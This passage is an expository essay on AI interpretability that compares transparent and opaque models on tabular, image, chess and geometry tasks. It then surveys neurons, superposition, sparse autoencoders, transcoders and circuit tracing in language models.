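The accuracy of the team's model varied by about two percentage points from one test portion to another, so despite its lead over XGBoost, the experiment supports only a tie. Rudin has warned that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, and that warning applies here too. Still, plain logistic regression also got 73.1% on the same inputs, which suggests that all the methods had reached the same limit on accuracy.

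All of those scores come from variables the team had already cut into ranges, such as "below 64". On the raw numbers, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and the same neural network to 68.4%. Preparing the variables therefore affected the scores several times more than the choice between the leading models did.

The same company had reported a similar result decades earlier. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Only comparisons on more datasets can settle the disagreement.

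### Benchmarks on tables

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, the paper concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data, which does not rule out a small average loss in performance.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216 datasets but compares interpretable methods only with each other. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were best at predicting numbers. An EBM learns a curve for each variable, and sometimes a surface for a pair of variables, and adds up their values. Linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, the methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Breiman's examples of simple models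 were mostly linear models and CART trees, so he and Rudin may disagree partly because they had different simple models in mind.

A public leaderboard called TabArena ranks transparent and opaque methods together. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each pair of methods competes on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings sets the expected chance of winning, with the default version of random forest, an older kind of tree ensemble, fixed at 1,000. In the standard Elo formula,

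$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the ranking from the autumn of 2026, with 99 entries on 51 datasets. A few of the rows show the pattern:

| Method | Kind | Elo | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Large tree ensemble | 1,336 | 18% |
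| EBM, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost, default settings | Large tree ensemble | 1,209 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | Large tree ensemble | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Linear model | 949 | 35% |

The last column shows how far below the listed method's error the lowest error achieved by any method was, averaged across datasets. By these ratings, a tuned XGBoost should beat a tuned EBM on about 66% of datasets, though the difference in error is small. The EBM should beat the random forest on 62%, even though the forest is much harder to trace. Among methods of this generation, then, a readable model is slightly less accurate than the best ensembles and at least as accurate as some others.

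Kumo-Tabular, in the top row, is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on a great many other tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Its rating implies that it should beat the EBM on almost 99% of datasets. A lead this large is recent. When *TabArena* (2025) appeared, the best LightGBM entry, another tree ensemble, was within 40 points of the top. By late 2026 it ranked 25th, and foundation models held the first ten places.

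Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks hadn't made much progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The new ranking is hard to reconcile with that claim if it is applied to tabular data in general. The claim could still hold for noisy problems, because the ranking doesn't separate noisy datasets from the rest, and a model can win often by small margins. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. There may still be no gap on data like FICO's, where all the models tie.

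A partly readable method can achieve some of the new accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of a foundation model with an explicit weighted vote among the labelled rows, so a reader can see which past cases counted and by how much. Over 55 datasets, the best of these versions averaged 82.88%, against 83.05% for a single copy of the original model. Making the last stage transparent therefore lost little accuracy, but the network still determines which rows count as similar, using numbers that have no labelled meaning.

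### Images and language

Rudin accepts that deep networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the absence of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed. The gap shows how much a system could gain by learning its own features instead. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a system loses by being transparent, because the runner-up was hardly transparent either.

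Rudin argues that networks for images can still be interpretable. One design, which she developed with Chen, Li and others, finds characteristic parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay. It classifies a new bird by adding up how closely parts of the photograph resemble these prototypes. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A later project examined an opaque model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. A simpler model built around that comparison did "nearly as well", according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk by Rudin. These designs are more transparent, but only part of their computation is visible. A reader can see that a patch was matched to a blue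 jay's head, but not how the network computed the resemblance, because that happens in ordinary network layers.

For open-ended language, the gap is so wide that benchmarks rarely measure it. Nobody has extended MYCIN's hand-written English templates to cover whatever a user might ask. The most determined attempt to hand-code common sense is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff wrote facts and rules for decades, eventually reaching tens of millions. Cyc can show the chain of reasoning behind a conclusion, but in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus recommended combining it with language models rather than replacing them.

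Predicting the next word is a very noisy problem, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Small models are still bad at it, so noise doesn't explain this case well. The other condition in Rudin's argument seems to fail, because no known class of simple functions comes close to what a good language model computes. Forty years of work on Cyc is strong evidence about what people can write by hand, but weaker evidence about whether a readable program for the job exists.

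### Stockfish

Most comparisons between approaches change everything at once. The chess engine Stockfish is an exception because its developers replaced one readable part with a neural network and left the rest of the program unchanged.

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring each position it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated the score with a hand-written formula that added up terms for concepts such as material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns, and it could print the value of each term for either side. Volunteers had refined the formula for years by playing huge numbers of test games. In August 2020 the developers added a network that takes in little more than which pieces stand on which squares relative to the king. They had trained it on millions of positions scored by Stockfish's own searches.

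The developers then played the two versions against each other with equal thinking time. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games on eight processor threads, the gain was 89. A player 93 points stronger can expect to score about 63%. The network version was stronger even though it examined fewer positions, because the network took longer to score each one. The developers had also tuned the search to suit the old formula, which if anything favoured the formula. Stockfish kept the formula for lopsided positions until the developers removed it in 2024.

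This is good evidence that transparency can reduce performance, since the readable version was strong and its developers had good reason to improve it. But Stockfish with the formula wasn't fully traceable either. Each score came with its reasons, but a single move could depend on millions of scores, so the trace was already too long for anyone to check when the developers gave up its readable steps. The formula's knowledge also remained useful, because the first network learned from scores the formula had shaped.

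### Networks that propose and programs that check

Stockfish's search can't verify the network's scores, so a bad score can lead to a bad move. In other hybrids, the network only makes suggestions, and a symbolic program rejects any it can't verify.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine derives every fact it can from the given diagram. If those facts don't include the goal, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use AB = AC, BD = DC and the shared side AD to derive that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, so the two angles are equal.

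The researchers tested several versions on 30 olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for choosing what to add, and 25 with the language model, which added no unchecked steps to the proofs. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues reported that a similar engine solved 21 of the problems without a network when combined with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. That reduced the network's lead over purely symbolic methods from seven problems to four. Symbolic methods can look weaker than they are because researchers have neglected them, as Rudin says of interpretable models.

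An AlphaGeometry proof passes the tests for readable steps and explicit links, and it faithfully records what the engine deduced. But it isn't a trace of the whole system, because it doesn't show why the language model suggested D or which other suggestions failed first. The Lean proofs that AI agents write have the same gap.

This arrangement also needs a checker, and checkers exist only where people can state exactly what counts as correct. People can do that for geometry and Lean proofs and for some properties of computer programs, but not for advice to a patient or a summary of a contract.

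### Where the cost comes from

Transparent systems don't always perform worse. The size of the gap depends a great deal on how much of the work is finding good variables. A credit bureau has already done most of that work before a lending model receives any data, so a model that adds up points can match a neural network. For a photograph or a page of text, a network has to find the variables itself, and people haven't been able to write down equally good ones. Chess is in between, because people had useful concepts for judging a position but the network still learned a better way to score it. The recent results on tables suggest that some gap remains even when the columns are meaningful.

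All of these comparisons are between a network and a different, more readable system, so none of them measures how tracing the network itself would affect its performance. Constraining a language model during training to make it more legible can reduce its performance, but tracing an ordinary network after training doesn't change its weights and so doesn't reduce its accuracy. When Stockfish's developers deleted their formula, they lost a readable account of each score. We can't tell from the network's playing strength whether someone could recover such an account from its weights.

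## The units of a network's computation

In the MYCIN consultation, "Enterobacteriaceae" appears as the conclusion of one rule and as a condition of another. A doctor can read the word, and it stands for the same family of bacteria wherever it occurs. Writing out a network's computation in readable steps requires units that people can also understand and that keep the same meaning throughout. Neurons are the obvious candidates because a network is already divided into them.

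Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Turning it up or down moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. A researcher could reasonably label that neuron "blue" in a trace. But many neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If "cat face or car front" appeared in a trace, a reader couldn't tell which of the two the network had found.

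### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks can store more features than they have neurons because features share neurons. For example, a layer with two activations can store three features.

Each state of such a layer is a point on a plane. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120° between any two arrows:

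$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network records that A is present by setting the two activations to (1, 0). A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the two products. When only A is present, the results for A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½. If the later layer sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, it gets the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

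Features interfere with each other when they occur together. With A and B both present, the arrows add up to (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the later layer finds the right features at half their strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel out, giving the same result as if no features were present. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, because most passages have nothing to do with Colorado or tetracycline. Larger layers can also represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

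Studying this layer one neuron at a time would be confusing. One neuron is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the other ignores A, is positive for B and is negative for C. The layer still distinguishes the three features as long as only one is active at a time. Its readable units are directions, and neither neuron lines up with all of them.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. If a layer with two neurons stored only two features, with arrows halfway between its axes, both neurons would respond to both features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who makes the same point in a glossary and adds that superposition does imply polysemantic neurons.

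### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find them without knowing in advance what they are or how many there are. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Researchers first run the model on a great deal of text and save its activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers $x$ for every token. The autoencoder's encoder turns $x$ into a strength $f_i$ for each entry in the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than $x$ has numbers. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the entries' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

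$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The other term penalizes every feature it uses, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. They also fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the $d_i$ very long.

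The two-dimensional layer shows why the penalty is necessary. Because A + B + C = 0, the point (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C, so both descriptions reconstruct the activations exactly. The strengths add up to 1 in the short description and 4 in the long one, so training favours the short one. This is the right choice if the network uses few features at a time, which researchers assume when they add the penalty to the loss. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If A is the only feature, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true value of 1. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths.

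The entries in the finished dictionary are identified only by number. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages on which it is strongest and have a reader, usually a language model but sometimes a person, propose a description. They can test the description by asking another model to use it to predict the entry's strength on new passages, then comparing the predictions with the real values. They can also add the entry's direction to the network's activations and see whether the output changes as the description suggests.

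A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Researchers put up with these problems because they thought the neurons themselves were unreadable. In 2026, several groups challenged that belief.

### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. The argument reached a much larger audience in October, when Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its original evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped propose features and circuits in *Zoom In*.

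That paper appeared to show a car feature in InceptionV1 spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts.

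Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while in the new version 99–100% were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had one for each kind. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. This is the essay's best evidence, although it concerns one family of image models and depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

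Neurons in most current language models are a little more complicated than those in the family-tree network. Each one compares the residual stream $x$ with two directions, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero, so $g$ acts as a gate. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed direction $w$ to the stream. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions, and Cammarata treats these "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

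Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from a broader idea of what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count three. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. The 90% mostly measures whether the things a neuron detects are related, whereas a reader of a trace needs to know which of them the neuron has detected this time.

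### Tests of the claim

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

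They also looked for the different jobs, or "modes", of each neuron. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for "Colorado" also had a rare mode for "Tornado", but the words share an ending, so it isn't obvious whether the neuron is doing one thing or two.

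Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

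Work on sparse dictionaries also gives some support for treating neurons as units of computation. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. Only those features corresponded stably to something in the MLP itself. The others varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. So in late layers, transcoder features and neurons are to some extent the same units.

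Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to Newsroom America's summary of their views, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

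*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so it matters a great deal which texts Goodfire used. Neurons with clear meanings on ordinary text might behave differently on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt.

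The most useful reply tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models:

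| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one line per neuron and 50 lines per page, a trace of the largest Gemma model would take about 5,700 pages for a single token. Goodfire's own figure also rises in this analysis. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert, which handles every token. If that expert counts too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, though a better way of ranking the neurons lowers this to 12%. These results are compatible with the claim that neurons are readable, but they show that readable neurons won't be enough for a short trace.

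A trace of one particular choice may need far fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that matter for the article "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions a great deal, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means identical predictions. Keeping only those six neurons and four "always on" neurons in the MLPs of those layers gave a divergence of just 0.053. The other layers kept all their neurons, however, so the ten neurons don't fully explain the choice.

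### Where superposition might remain

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If both had it, the interference would produce too much noise, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile for the network. The stream also needs compression much more, because all the layers share it, while each layer has its own neurons.

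If Linsefors is right, researchers can read neurons individually but still can't read the stream one number at a time. The connections between units would also be harder to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic, but its main concern applies even to perfectly readable units. Units connected through a crowded stream can appear to have strong connections that do nothing useful. In the two-dimensional layer, a unit that detects B receives −½ whenever A is present, even if A and B are unrelated.

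### What a unit responds to and what it does

A programmer could replace "Enterobacteriaceae" with "p17" throughout MYCIN's rules, and the program would reach the same conclusions. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names, which he called wishful mnemonics. Naming a procedure UNDERSTAND shows what its programmer hopes it does. A symbol's meaning in the program depends on which rules can conclude it and which rules use it.

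Most labels for neurons are based only on the text that activates them, so they describe when a neuron fires but not how it affects the model's output. This can make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", but an automatically generated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

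A label based only on output would also be incomplete. A reader who saw only "John" could not tell whether the model was dealing with passwords or scripture. A good entry in a trace would give both the condition and the effect, so it would look more like a small rule than a symbol.

Weak activations are harder to label than strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a tiny part of its causal effect, and that the inputs causing weaker activations are often very different. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. The two results may be compatible, since 3% of all tokens is far more than the handful of top examples a labeller usually reads. But a label based on that handful could still miss most of what the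 neuron does.

Directions might not have fixed meanings either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, whereas in the two-dimensional layer, doubling the amount of A just gives more A. Hewitt also made two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated task. Because Hewitt trained these vectors to have this effect, they don't show that a model's own features behave the same way, but they do show that a direction's effect at one strength is not enough to establish what it means.

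### Splitting the weights

The closest thing a network has to MYCIN's fixed rules is its weights, which stay the same for every input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split these up directly, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W x \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

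Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ its input contains and adds a proportional amount of $u_c$ to the matrix's output. Like a rule, it therefore has a condition and an effect. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still work if the network uses superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and the method looks for one in which as few subcomponents as possible matter on any given input. A separate network predicts which subcomponents matter for each input. During training, the method removes the ones predicted to be unimportant, partly or completely, in whichever combinations do the most damage. If two subcomponents had large effects that cancelled out, removing both would do no harm and they would seem irrelevant, but removing only one would show that they matter.

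The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that this produced about 10,000 subcomponents across 24 matrices. Many are active in recognisable contexts, and some in the attention layers span several heads. One subcomponent responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". The researchers changed its $u_c$ to the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o", and the model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face. The change worked without further training, which is good evidence that they had understood what the subcomponent does.

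Linsefors, who worked on VPD, also uses its results as evidence about superposition. The method found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas a network that packed extra mechanisms into its neurons should have more subcomponents than neurons. But this result comes from one very small model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes tests on two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, with mixed results. Without two of VPD's training terms, including the one for removing subcomponents in any combination, the subcomponents became easier to interpret but less useful for editing the model. Training for parts that are easy to interpret may therefore conflict with training for parts that are safe to change. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant also expected VPD to struggle to separate circuits in the same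 layer that are all active on every token.

### Concepts without names

All of these labels rely on words people already have. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers will soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He also thinks other tools could help break such solutions into manageable parts.

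In "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Been Kim and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether people can learn a network's unnamed concepts from examples. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, and searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. To find concepts that were new to people, they compared these directions with AlphaZero's activations on human games. They then used example positions to try to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and discarded the concepts it couldn't learn.

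Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They solved some unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. Their scores improved, and Newsroom America reports that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, though it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was. With only four players, it is also hard to rule out luck or the effect of practice.

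If the improvement is real, a unit can be at least partly readable before anyone has named it. People often learn concepts this way, as when a trainee radiologist learns to recognise a suspicious shadow from hundreds of scans. But a grandmaster who can use a concept may not be able to say when it applies, and a doctor would need to know that to challenge a rule like MYCIN's. The study also taught grandmasters only the concepts that the weaker AlphaZero had managed to learn, so nobody knows whether people could have learned the others.

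## Tracing the links from input to output

Line 5 of the MYCIN consultation cites the earlier lines and the rule that led to it. A list of the features or neurons active while a language model answered a question doesn't show such links. It might include "Texas", but a reader couldn't tell what had activated "Texas" or whether it affected the answer. To find the links, researchers look for the circuit behind a particular behaviour. Its parts can be features, neurons or whole attention heads.

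### A circuit traced by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the best-known early circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, dropping any that occur twice and giving the one left. The paper identified 26 heads that together do roughly the same.

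The researchers worked backwards from the output using a technique called path patching. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the signal one head sent directly to a later part of the network with the signal it would have sent for the second version. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, that link mattered. Once they knew which heads acted directly on the output, they searched for the heads that acted on those.

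| Group | Heads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
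| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The circuit detects the repeated name in two ways. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend directly to the first. Separately, a previous token head marks the word "went" as coming after "John", and an induction head at the second "John" attends to the word with that mark. Either way, the network now has the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, "to", and write it into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. The name movers copy almost any name they attend to, so this determines whether they copy Mary or John.

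Wang and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict a mistake. If the network relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name should make it more likely to prefer the wrong name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

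When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. Disabling an important part of a network can therefore make it look useless. In MYCIN, a doctor could safely work out what a rule contributed by deleting it, because removing one rule would never make another do something new.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, even though the model couldn't do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP layer after the first. A head is a very large unit that has many unrelated functions on other kinds of text. Later researchers therefore tried to trace links between features.

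### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make the links between features hard to calculate. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on all those neurons. Transcoder features stand in for the whole MLP layer, so a researcher can calculate the links without going through the neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used this property to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas path patching needs a separate run for every link.

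Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that most later work builds on. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. Each feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer and helps to predict the MLP output there and at all later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

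Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training uses the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

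Cross-layer transcoders give shorter traces than ordinary transcoders because their features can write to many layers at once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model really does this, the shorter trace leaves out real steps.

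Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which often produces different text from the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct this model in two ways. They add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. They also freeze the attention weights, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up for whatever the features get wrong.

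### From weights to a graph

With attention and rescaling frozen, the route from one feature to the next involves only multiplication and addition. The link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source on this prompt, $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. To calculate $w_{s\to t}$, a program follows what $s$ writes into the residual stream along every route that reaches $t$ without passing through another feature. Some routes run straight along the stream and others go through the frozen attention heads. The program then measures how much of what arrives lies in the direction that $t$ reads.

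Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and four inputs:

| Source | Strength × weight | Link |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "say a capital" | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "say Houston" | 1 × −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error term | | 0.3 |

The total, 2.7, is the strength of the feature's activation. The graph can break down "Texas" and "say a capital" in the same way, back to the words of the prompt, but not the error term, which has no inputs and no label.

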